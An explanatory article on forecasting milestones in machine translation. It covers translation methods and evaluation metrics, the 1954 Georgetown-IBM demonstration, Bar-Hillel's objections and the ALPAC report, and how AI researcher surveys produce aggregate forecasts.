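# Forecasting milestones in machine translation

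## How machines translate and how translations are judged

Machine translation is the use of computers to turn text or speech in one human language into another. Researchers have worked on it since about 1950, and people have been predicting when it would succeed for nearly as long. Most of the early predictions came from scientists and engineers close to the work. Since 2016, surveys have also asked AI researchers when machines will achieve particular feats, such as matching an amateur who is fluent in both languages. Judging any of these predictions requires knowing how the machines work, since each method uses a different kind of data, and how people decide that one translation is better than another.

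### Four approaches and the data they need

The oldest approach relies on rules that linguists write by hand. A famous public demonstration in 1954 worked this way, and the method survives for small languages. Trosterud (2012) describes a system that translates North Saami, a language of northern Scandinavia, into Norwegian with the open-source platform Apertium. The program splits each word into its stem and endings and, where a word form has several possible readings, picks one. It then looks up the stems in a bilingual dictionary, reorders the words, changes their grammatical features to suit Norwegian, and generates the Norwegian word forms. These steps require people who know the grammar, but no stock of translated text. Giellatekno's *Machine Translation*, a page by the language-technology group behind the Saami work, lists the components as grammatical analysers, bilingual dictionaries,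 transfer rules and a generation component. Much of the work of building them has to be redone for each new pair of languages.

Around 1990 researchers at IBM replaced the rules with counting. Their raw material was parallel text, meaning the same content in two languages, aligned sentence by sentence; the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, published in English and French, were an early supply. Suppose a collection pairs "la puerta" with "the door" and "la mesa" with "the table". "La" occurs beside "the" twice, but beside "door" and "table" only once each, so the program raises its estimate that "la" corresponds to "the". That leaves "puerta" as the likeliest partner for "door". Over millions of sentences the same procedure yields probabilities for words and short phrases. To translate a foreign sentence f, the program searches for the English sentence e with the highest value of

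P(e) × P(f | e)

Here P(f | e) is the probability of the foreign sentence f given the English sentence e, and P(e) is the probability that e occurs in English. Estimating P(e) takes only English text, which is plentiful, but estimating P(f | e) takes parallel text, which is scarce for most language pairs.

Neural machine translation, which displaced the statistical method around 2016, also trains on parallel text but uses a single network for the whole task. The network converts the source sentence into lists of numbers, then produces the translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the source and the words already produced. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the word a human translator chose becomes more probable. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log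 P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), where x is the source sentence and yₜ is the t-th word of the human translation. The output reads far more smoothly than that of a statistical system because each word depends on all the words before it. But a network trained on only a few thousand sentence pairs translates poorly. Engineers partly overcome this by training one network on many languages and by generating artificial sentence pairs from text in a single language.

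A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, also trains by predicting the next word, but on general text, most of it in one language at a time. Translation is one of many skills it learns, helped by bilingual pages and phrasebooks that happen to be in the training text. Developers often add translation examples later. This approach now dominates. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which teams translate the same unseen texts. Most of the 36 submissions used LLMs, usually after further training on translation data. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 language pairs.

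LLMs also allow in-context learning, in which the model uses material in its prompt without any change to its trained weights. A user can paste in a word list, some pages of grammar or a few translated sentences, and the model may apply them to the next sentence. So the dictionaries and grammars used in rule-based systems have become useful again. The 2026 conference programme, which the reference site Machine Translate reproduces in *WMT26*, lists uses of such material in both rule-based systems and prompts. Flammie Pirinen entered an Apertium system for Northern Sámi and English, built by combining existing dictionaries and adapting rules. Qimin Sheng and colleagues compared vocabulary with grammatical information as prompt material for translating Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, into German.

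### Common and low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text to train on and little or no parallel text. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are low-resource. Developers can collect many millions of sentence pairs for English and French, so even rare words appear in several contexts. In the data for a small language, such words may appear once or never, and the problem is worse in languages where a verb has dozens or hundreds of forms.

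Models also tend to mix in or switch to better-documented languages. At the 2025 competition, Kocmi and colleagues found that some systems asked to translate into Marathi produced a mixture of Marathi and Hindi, or mostly Hindi, which uses the same script. Kannada has its own script, but many faulty Kannada outputs contained the one used for Hindi.

Annotators in that competition scored each passage from 0 to 100, and the results differed greatly between languages. The best system for English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, averaged 11.5, while the best systems for the other thirteen pairs scored this way averaged between 82.0 and 94.5. The scores are not strictly comparable, because each language had its own annotators and the Maasai annotators agreed poorly with one another, but strict marking is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points. English to Bhojpuri had the highest average,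 94.5, although the organisers class Bhojpuri and Maasai as the two lowest-resource languages in the test. Bhojpuri probably scored so well because it is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script. Similarity to a well-documented language seems to matter as much as the amount of text in the language itself.

A forecast about "translation" in general can come true for English to Czech and fail for English to Maasai in the same year. Competitions have only begun to cover the harder cases. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) lists Northern Sámi and two small languages of northern Italy, Ladin and Ligurian, among the new target languages.

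### Scoring against a reference translation

Human evaluation can take months, and nobody can reuse the labour for the next system. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed a cheap substitute: compare the machine's output with a reference, a translation that a professional has already made, and count the overlap. BLEU counts what share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference. In Papineni (2002) the reasoning is that matching single words account for adequacy (whether the content is there), and longer matches account for fluency. With p₁ to p₄ as the four shares,

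BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference. Without it, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

For example, the German sentence "Die Brücke wird am Dienstag wieder geöffnet" might have the reference translation "The bridge will open again on Tuesday." One machine might produce "The bridge will open again on Thursday." Another might produce "On Tuesday the bridge reopens." The first is fluent but gives the wrong day. Counting the full stop as a word, it shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 5 of its 7 pairs of consecutive words, 4 of its 6 triples and 3 of its 5 runs of four. These fractions give it a BLEU score of 0.71, or 71 on the usual scale of 100. The second is correct but shares no run of three words with the reference, so its BLEU score on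 this one sentence is zero.

Maja Popović introduced chrF in 2015. It compares sequences of characters where BLEU compares words. Machine Translate notes that word matching works badly in languages with many word forms, and that character sequences allow credit for a different form of the right word. The score combines precision P, the share of the output's character sequences that also occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output:

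chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The standard settings average P and R over sequences of one to six characters and set β to 2, which gives recall more weight, according to *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, documentation from the translation software company Language Weaver. The counts for the output with "Thursday", excluding spaces, are as follows.

| Sequence length | In the output | In the reference | Shared | Precision | Recall |
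|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 32 | 31 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 32 | 31 | 28 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 31 | 30 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 30 | 29 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 29 | 28 | 22 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Precision averages 0.821 and recall 0.849, so chrF is 5 × 0.821 × 0.849 / (4 × 0.821 + 0.849) = 0.84, or 84 out of 100. The correct translation, "On Tuesday the bridge reopens.", has a chrF of 44 by the same calculation.

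Such accidents partly cancel out over a whole test set. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models, reproduces the 2026 competition's figures for how well automatic scores match human ones. chrF reached 0.890 when comparing whole systems but only 0.601 on individual passages, on measures where 1 is perfect. There may be no better metric than chrF for the languages with the least data. Kocmi and colleagues fell back on a variant of it for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had established that more sophisticated automatic metrics work for those languages.

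A weakness of automatic metrics, many of which are neural networks trained to imitate human ratings, is that developers can train a system to score well on them. In 2025, some teams used one of the organisers' metrics directly as a training signal. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower.

### Human judgement

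From 2008 to 2016, the WMT competition's official method was ranking, in which judges saw several translations of a sentence and put them in order. Rankings show which system is better but not how good any of them is. In 2017 the organisers changed to direct assessment, in which judges score each translation on a continuous scale for how well it conveys the meaning. For budget reasons, many of the judges were crowd workers or the competing researchers.

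Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested how much the choice of judges and method matters. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained annotators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity. A major error, which may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place, adds 5 points. A minor error adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerns only punctuation. A passage too garbled to analyse scores 25, the maximum. Lower totals are better, and zero is perfect.

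In the bridge example, writing "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" is a major mistranslation because it changes the meaning, so it carries a 5-point penalty. "On Tuesday the bridge reopens." has no errors.

| Output | BLEU (high is good) | chrF (high is good) | MQM (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will open again on Thursday. | 71 | 84 | 5 |
| On Tuesday the bridge reopens. | 0 | 44 | 0 |

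Five points is a lot for one short sentence, since even the weakest of the seven machine systems in the study's English-to-German test averaged 2.99 points per passage.

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-score leading entries from the 2020 competition with the whole document in view. In Chinese to English, the competition's own ratings had put a human translation last, behind eight machine systems. Crowd workers gave those ratings by comparing each output with a reference translation, without looking at the Chinese. Under MQM, the same human translation averaged 3.62 penalty points and the best machine 5.03. Crowd workers also seemed to prefer literal translations to free ones. These results are weak evidence about current systems, since in 2025 human translations reached the top group in only six of fifteen language pairs.

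MQM ratings are also noisy. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of MQM annotators was 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, where 1 is perfect agreement. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found that annotators agree more when they see two translations of the same sentence side by side.

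LLMs can also judge translations cheaply, but it is not yet clear what they favour. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ranked the 2026 entries with an LLM judge. Machine translations corrected by people had the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may favour polished text, or it may penalise free translations, much as BLEU does. Kim and colleagues had no human scores to show which.

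### The parts of a milestone forecast

In these forecasts, a milestone is a described task, and the forecaster tries to predict when a machine will first achieve it. The description needs to specify the languages, the kind of text, and whether the machine works from writing or live speech. It also needs a standard of comparison, because a tourist with good German, a trained amateur and a professional legal translator have very different levels of skill. "Computers will soon translate as well as people" is too loose to count as a forecast of a milestone because it leaves out these details.

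A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether the event has happened. Suppose someone had forecast in 2015 that a machine would outdo a professional translator on Chinese news by 2020. That forecast would have been right according to the competition's ratings but wrong according to the MQM scores for the same texts. Few forecasts about translation have included a criterion precise enough to settle such a case, so a later reader often has to choose one.

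The last part is the probability that the event will happen by a given date. "Fifty per cent by 2030" means that the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to happen by the end of 2030. If it happens in 2027, or still has not happened in 2035, that alone does not prove the forecaster wrong. Judging the forecaster fairly requires checking many such forecasts to see whether events given a fifty per cent chance happen about half the time.

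## The first forecasts: from Weaver's memorandum to the ALPAC report, 1949 to 1966

In 1954 Leon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University in Washington, expected machines to translate in important fields within about five years. He was wrong because he generalised from a demonstration whose sentences his own team had prepared. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued that no imaginable program could do the work of a good human translator. He understood the difficulty much better than Dostert and was right for about half a century, but he was eventually proved wrong because he mistook the limits of the programming methods he knew for limits on machines in general.

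### Weaver's memorandum

Both men were responding to an idea from Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation in New York. In 1947 he wrote to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that when he looked at a Russian article he imagined it was "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols". Wartime cryptographers had apparently broken codes without knowing the language of the message, and Weaver wondered whether their methods could also translate. Wiener thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague, and their emotional associations too wide, for mechanical translation to be very promising.

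Weaver developed the idea anyway in a memorandum, *Translation* (1949). His main evidence was a wartime story about a mathematician who had learned Turkish in Istanbul. The mathematician wrote a message of about 100 words in Turkish and encoded it as a column of five-digit numbers. By the next day a colleague who knew no Turkish, and did not know the message was in Turkish, had recovered it almost perfectly. Weaver guessed that the colleague had used the frequencies of letters and letter combinations, and that some of these patterns are common to all languages.

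The story gives less support to the idea than Weaver thought. The colleague recovered the Turkish text without translating it or knowing what it meant. A code-breaker undoes an encoding that somebody applied to a text, but nobody writes a Russian article by encoding an English one. Hutchins (1999), the historian of machine translation, writes that researchers very soon recognised the fallacy. The comparison still proved useful. IBM's statistical method of around 1990 also treats a foreign sentence as if it were a scrambled version of an English one, though it uses parallel text to estimate the scrambling.

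Weaver also proposed a way to deal with words that have several meanings. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and a reader who sees only that word cannot tell which, but can usually decide after seeing enough words on either side. Weaver knew that a computer could not store every phrase. A vocabulary of 2,000 words gives 4 million possible pairs, which he thought manageable, but 32 million billion possible sequences of five words. He suggested that the machine might consult only the most informative neighbours, such as nearby nouns, and called for statistical studies of how much context different kinds of text require.

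Weaver thought that perfect translation was almost surely unattainable, that translation with some stated percentage of error was almost surely attainable, and that technical writing would be easier to translate than literature. These guesses have held up well, but nobody could have scored them as forecasts because he gave neither a date nor an error rate.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954 a team from Georgetown and IBM showed a translation program to scientists, officials and journalists at IBM's headquarters in New York. IBM described the demonstration in a press release, *701 Translator* (1954). An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations, taking six or seven seconds for each. The team used more than sixty sentences about politics, law, mathematics, chemistry, metallurgy, communications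 and military affairs. The program had a dictionary of 250 Russian words and six rules for changing word order, choosing between meanings, and leaving out or inserting words.

The rules used numbered tags that linguists had attached to dictionary entries. The Russian word *o* can mean "about" or "of", and its entry carried the tag 141. When the program reached that tag, it checked the tag on the preceding word and printed "about" if it was 241 or "of" if it was 242. *Nauka*, "science", carried 242, so *nauka o* came out as "science of". Someone who knew Russian had to choose the tag for *nauka* beforehand, and would have had to do the same for every other word that might come before *o*.

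For the demonstration, the linguists first wrote the Russian sentences and then worked out which tags would lead to the right English. They tried the procedure on officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and who produced correct translations by following the instructions by hand. The team loaded the words and rules into the computer only after this test. The six rules covered every word in every sentence because the linguists had fitted the rules and sentences to one another. A perfect score on these sentences therefore could not show how often the program would succeed on a text that its makers had never seen.

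Dostert himself was fairly careful. *Robot translates nimbly* (Kenny, 1954), a report for the *Christian Science Monitor*, recorded his warning that it was not yet possible to put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he also forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence", the conversion of meaning between languages by computer "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". According to IBM, he estimated that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as one hundred rules. Other participants and newspapers repeated the same span of years. Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that IBM expected to have a computer designed for translation in three to five years. A Toronto newspaper ran the headline "Electronic translations possible in five years", according to a list of press coverage called *Georgetown-IBM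 experiment*. The historian Hutchins (1994), in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*, calls the demonstration possibly the most influential publicity that machine translation has ever received.

Dostert's forecast has a deadline, January 1959 at the latest, but he did not say how good the translations had to be, whether people could correct them, or which areas counted as important. "May well" could mean a probability of 50 or 90 per cent. Even so, the forecast fails on any reasonable reading. The best evidence is *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 1964 to advise the government agencies paying for the research. The report records that when the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, it had to resort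 to postediting, in which a person corrects the machine's output. The corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division ran a larger service, which translated about 100,000 Russian words a day and became fully operational in February 1964, five years after Dostert's deadline. It served a single pair of languages and also relied on posteditors.

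ALPAC also printed four systems' recent translations of the same Russian article about space biology beside sentences from 1954. The 1954 sentences, such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil", were easier to read. Ten years later, a system based on Georgetown's rendered guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets" and left many words in Russian. The Air Force system translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". The later output was harder to read because the systems were translating a real article, whose words and constructions had not been chosen to suit their rules.

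### Bar-Hillel's argument

Research funding followed the publicity. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The present status of automatic translation of languages*, cites an estimate that the United States spent about $1.5 million on research connected with machine translation in 1958, and that about 150 people worked on it full or part time. He had already told the US Office of Naval Research in a 1959 survey that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable goal. By this he meant translation without human help that was comparable in quality to a qualified translator's. He favoured partly automated systems in which people did the difficult parts.

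His best-known argument for this view, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, appeared as an appendix to the 1960 survey. It tells of a boy who looks for a missing toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen."

Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. Most languages use different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Any reader immediately chooses the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

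Weaver proposed working out a word's meaning from the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this only works for readers who already understand what the words refer to. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The two sentences contain the same words, so a program that took "pen" to mean a writing instrument whenever "inkstand" appeared nearby would be right about the first and wrong about the second. A reader can tell them apart by knowing that an inkstand is larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. No dictionary or grammar of the time gave a computer that information.

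Bar-Hillel's colleagues objected that somebody could supply the computer with the information. He answered that this would require a universal encyclopedia, and that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. He accepted that a machine might conceivably make such inferences, but knew of no serious proposal for getting it to do so in the same circumstances as a person.

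Bar-Hillel allowed that a whole scientific article might contain no sentence of this kind. But as long as such sentences sometimes occurred, he thought, a service that claimed to match a qualified human would need a posteditor. He also warned that early successes led researchers to overestimate their progress. Programs might reduce the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, and researchers then supposed that little work remained. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20 per cent of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80 per cent, and some of it to be impossible.

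Bar-Hillel was right that choosing the correct meaning of "pen" requires knowledge about boxes and playpens, which Dostert's hundred rules would not have provided. The weak step is his reply to his colleagues, in which he pictured people either writing down every fact or programming the inferences by hand. Developers of large language models instead train a network to predict the next word. The network predicts better if its weights capture regularities such as what people keep in playpens and what they fill with ink, so it picks up some knowledge of the world without anyone listing the facts. That knowledge is incomplete and sometimes wrong, but it does not have to be a universal encyclopedia to settle most of the ambiguities in ordinary writing.

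Bar-Hillel's final step also demands too much of machines. Human translators make mistakes too, so a machine that occasionally chooses the wrong sense of "pen" could still match them overall. At the 2025 WMT competition, machine translations without human postediting outranked the human translations in most language pairs. That is good evidence against his conclusion for the languages and texts tested, but weaker evidence about the weakness he identified, because an average over many passages can hide failures on the few sentences that require knowledge of the world.

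A current model would very probably translate Bar-Hillel's passage correctly, but this would prove little, because people have discussed the example in print for more than sixty years and the answer is almost certainly in the training data. A better test would use new pairs of sentences in which changing one object changes the correct translation of an ambiguous word. Some languages, such as Maasai, still fit his forecast, but probably mainly because there is too little text to learn from.

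Other researchers agreed that the problem was difficult but not that it would stay unsolved. Victor Yngve of MIT wrote in 1964 that the field had met a "semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would come only when a machine could understand the text. He nevertheless told ALPAC that he was convinced fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, though it was "anybody's guess" how soon. Bar-Hillel moved toward the opposite view, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific text (Bar-Hillel, 1962). He had good evidence that the approaches of his day were at an impasse, but he had no evidence about untried methods, which he needed to justify "never".

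### What ALPAC measured

The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation sponsored ALPAC, and John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. The committee asked whether machine translation was good enough to use and whether the government needed it.

The ALPAC report's evidence on quality came mainly from an experiment by the psychologist John Carroll. He took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book and mixed their sentences so that no rater saw two versions of the same sentence. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated how intelligible each sentence was, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear). The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could grasp the general idea only after considerable study.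 Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones. Another eighteen raters, who knew Russian, put the translations in much the same order.

Postediting helped some translators and hindered others. When 23 translators tried it, the four fastest produced 34 per cent less than they did when translating from scratch, and the four slowest produced 37 per cent more.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Quality, in ALPAC's judgement |
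|---|---|---|
| Government staff translators | $40 | Good |
| Outside contractors | $33 | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | Fair |
| Machine translation with postediting | $36 | Fair |
| Machine translation alone | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |

The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that sent work to part-time translators at home, was cheaper and faster than the Air Force's machine translation service. It promised 100 pages in 30 days, whereas the machine service took 109 days on average to process a document, mostly because of postediting, production and queues. The machine service's cost figures leave out overheads, so the true difference in cost was probably larger.

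Unedited output was cheap to produce but slow to read, and ALPAC calculated when the saving would disappear. The saving S, in dollars per 1,000 words, was

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader needs to read 1,000 words of machine and human translation. The committee put W at $10 and assumed from Carroll's results that machine output took twice as long to read as human translation, 0.16 hours per 1,000 words instead of 0.08. The saving is then S = 13.97 − 0.80N dollars per 1,000 words, so machine output saved money only for documents with 17 readers or fewer. One agency routinely distributed 175 copies of most of its translations.

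This calculation is weaker than it looks. In a separate study also cited by the committee, physics readers were only 21 per cent slower with unedited machine output, although their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. At that speed, the break-even point rises to between 65 and 85 readers. The committee also assumed that every copy had a reader, while complaining elsewhere that agencies commissioned translations nobody read. If half of the 175 copies went unread, unedited output would have roughly broken even, leaving aside the cost of misunderstandings. A comparison of finished documents was similarly weak. Seven editors generally preferred the Joint Publications Research Service's translations to the Air Force's, but there were only five of each, and the worst was an unedited human draft. The difference was not statistically significant on a test that Carroll applied.

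ALPAC concluded that there was no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The US Employment Service in Washington listed some 500 translators looking for work and had no requests for a full-time one. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the United States as a whole about $22 million. ALPAC suggested that heavy users of Russian articles might do better to learn to read Russian, which took a scientist 200 hours or less. Its conclusions on demand applied mainly to English speakers, however. In a sample of 3,000 physics abstracts, 76 per cent of the papers were in English, and the committee noted that scientists with other native languages had a greater need for translation.

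The committee defined machine translation as producing useful text with no human translation or editing. It found that nobody had done this for general scientific writing and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought a quick breakthrough very unlikely but said no one could rule it out. Its forecast was more careful than Dostert's or Bar-Hillel's because it covered only the near future and rested on tests of ordinary text.

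### What happened to the funding

The government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years, more than it spent on translation itself in a year. ALPAC still wanted the government to support the computational study of language as a science, and to pay for practical improvements such as computer-made glossaries and better ways of evaluating translations. In a test by the West German armed forces, translators without such glossaries needed on average 66 per cent more time than those who had them. Before publication, some people feared that readers would use the committee's conclusions to justify ending all support for computational linguistics, so Pierce added a statement proposing $2.5 to $3 million a year for the field.

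Most funding for machine translation ended after the ALPAC report, although accounts differ on how completely and for how long. Hutchins (1996) writes that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years and spread the message that machine translation was hopeless. In *Machine translation over fifty years*, Hutchins (2001) writes that it virtually ended US research for more than a decade. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found projects still running at the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA, though he judged that "the bloom is now off the rose". Pangeanic, a translation company, calls the report's impact exaggerated in some respects and points to work that continued at Wayne State University in Detroit. According to Hutchins, researchers turned after 1966 to systems that relied on human assistance and to tools for translators, much as Bar-Hillel had recommended.

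## What AI researchers forecast about translation in four surveys

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has surveyed hundreds and later thousands of AI researchers, using nearly the same questions each time. In three of the questions, respondents estimate when a machine will be able to translate about as well as a fluent amateur, when one will learn to translate a new language from subtitled films, and when one will translate a newly discovered language using a single bilingual document.

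In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching the fluent amateur milestone by 2024, the subtitled films one by 2026 and the single document one by about 2033. These forecasts are much easier to check than Dostert's, because each has a described task and a probability. But different question wording, or a different way of combining the same answers, could have moved some of these dates by several years.

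### Who answered

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They emailed the researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and they did not mention its content in the invitation. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the survey with almost all the questions unchanged. For the third survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal. They also offered respondents $50, after a trial in which payment raised the response rate.

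| Survey | Whom the researchers invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors in six leading conferences and journals in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published it in September 2026. Baobao Zhang and colleagues followed up the 2016 survey with one in 2019, but it is hard to compare with the others because they changed many of the questions, as AI Impacts notes.

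Each translation forecast comes from far fewer people than these totals, because each respondent saw only a random selection of the tasks. In 2016, 42 people answered the question about the fluent amateur, 38 the one about subtitled films and 35 the one about the single document, so the 2016 translation dates depend heavily on who happened to receive each question. In 2023, each respondent received four of the 39 tasks, giving about 250 estimates per task.

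Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have had unusual views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. In 2023, however, only 7.6 per cent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when machines would match people at everything, so enthusiasts for the subject probably did not dominate. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers working in industry were only 61 per cent as common among respondents as among people who ignored the invitation. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, though seniority made little difference to the forecasts that the team checked.

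Where respondents took their first degree made more difference. In 2016, those with first degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected this to take 74 years. The gap varied for nearer events, with the two groups almost agreeing about truck driving (10.2 and 10.6 years) but not about retail sales (10.0 and 20.2 years). Grace and colleagues did not break down the translation forecasts by region, so it is unclear how much a different mix of respondents would have changed them.

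The respondents were experts in machine learning, not necessarily in translation or forecasting. They probably knew better than most linguists how fast the methods were improving, but some of what they had to estimate, such as how well an untrained bilingual translates a difficult text, lies outside their field.

### What "feasible" means

Respondents forecast when a task would become feasible, not when somebody would release a translation system. In the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues define a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs in the field could build a system for it in under a year. They told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

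This definition keeps questions about business and regulation out of the forecast, but it also makes the forecast harder to judge, since a task can become feasible without anyone doing it. This matters little for the fluent amateur milestone, because companies have strong reasons to build good translators for popular languages. It matters much more for the single bilingual document milestone, because hardly anyone would pay for a system designed for that situation. If no such system exists in 2033, the forecast may still be right, and a judge would have to estimate what a leading laboratory could have built by then.

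The abstract of the 2016 survey paper also overstates the translation forecast. Grace and colleagues write there that researchers predict AI "will outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024. The survey question required the machine only to be about as good as a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. The caption to the paper's chart of milestones makes a similar mistake by describing every milestone as matching expert or professional performance. Anyone who read only the abstract would naturally judge the 2024 forecast against professional translators, and could mark it wrong when the respondents had forecast something easier.

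### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers, each a year and a probability. Half the respondents received the fixed-probabilities form and said how many years it would take for a task to have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half received the fixed-years form and gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 each person kept the same form for the whole questionnaire.

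The researchers then turned each person's three points into a smooth curve that gives the probability for every year. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 1:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. The least-squares fit uses the k and θ that minimize the sum of (F(tᵢ) − pᵢ)² over the three answers, where pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave for year tᵢ.

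The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance within 3 years, 50 per cent within 10 and 90 per cent within 30. The closest gamma curve gives roughly 12, 48 and 92 per cent at those times, and it reaches 50 per cent after about 10.4 years.

Finally, the researchers average the curves, taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each year to get the aggregate forecast. Its 50 per cent date is not the average of the respondents' own 50 per cent dates. For example, an optimist might think a task has an even chance of becoming feasible within 5 years, and a sceptic within 30 years. If both have gamma curves with k = 1, each curve is F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the person's own 50 per cent date.

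| Years after the survey | Optimist | Sceptic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 11% | 30% |
| 10.9 | 78% | 22% | 50% |
| 17.5 | 91% | 33% | 62% |
| 30 | 98% | 50% | 74% |

The average of 5 and 30 years is 17.5 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent after only 10.9 years. By then the optimist is fairly confident, and the sceptic's small probability brings the mean up to one half.

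Averaging probabilities works better than averaging dates because some people answer "never". In 2023 the researchers recorded such answers as 100 million years, and a single one would make an average of dates useless. In an average of curves, that person adds almost nothing in any year. But a group of such people can still delay the aggregate forecast considerably. Suppose six people out of ten have the optimist's curve and the other four say "never". The average reaches 50 per cent only when the six optimists reach 83 per cent, after 12.9 years, although most of the group gave a 50 per cent chance within 5 years.

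Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers, questioned these choices. He replaced the gamma curve with a more flexible one that matches each person's three answers exactly, which made only a small difference to the combined result. He also took the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the mean. In the example with ten people, the median curve reaches 50 per cent after 5 years, because the four people who said "never" are a minority and the median ignores how extreme they are. Adamczewski did not claim that the median is clearly better, and it is unclear what would settle the question. A reader who wants to know what the field as a whole believes has some reason to want both, since the mean keeps the views of the minority and the median represents a typical respondent.

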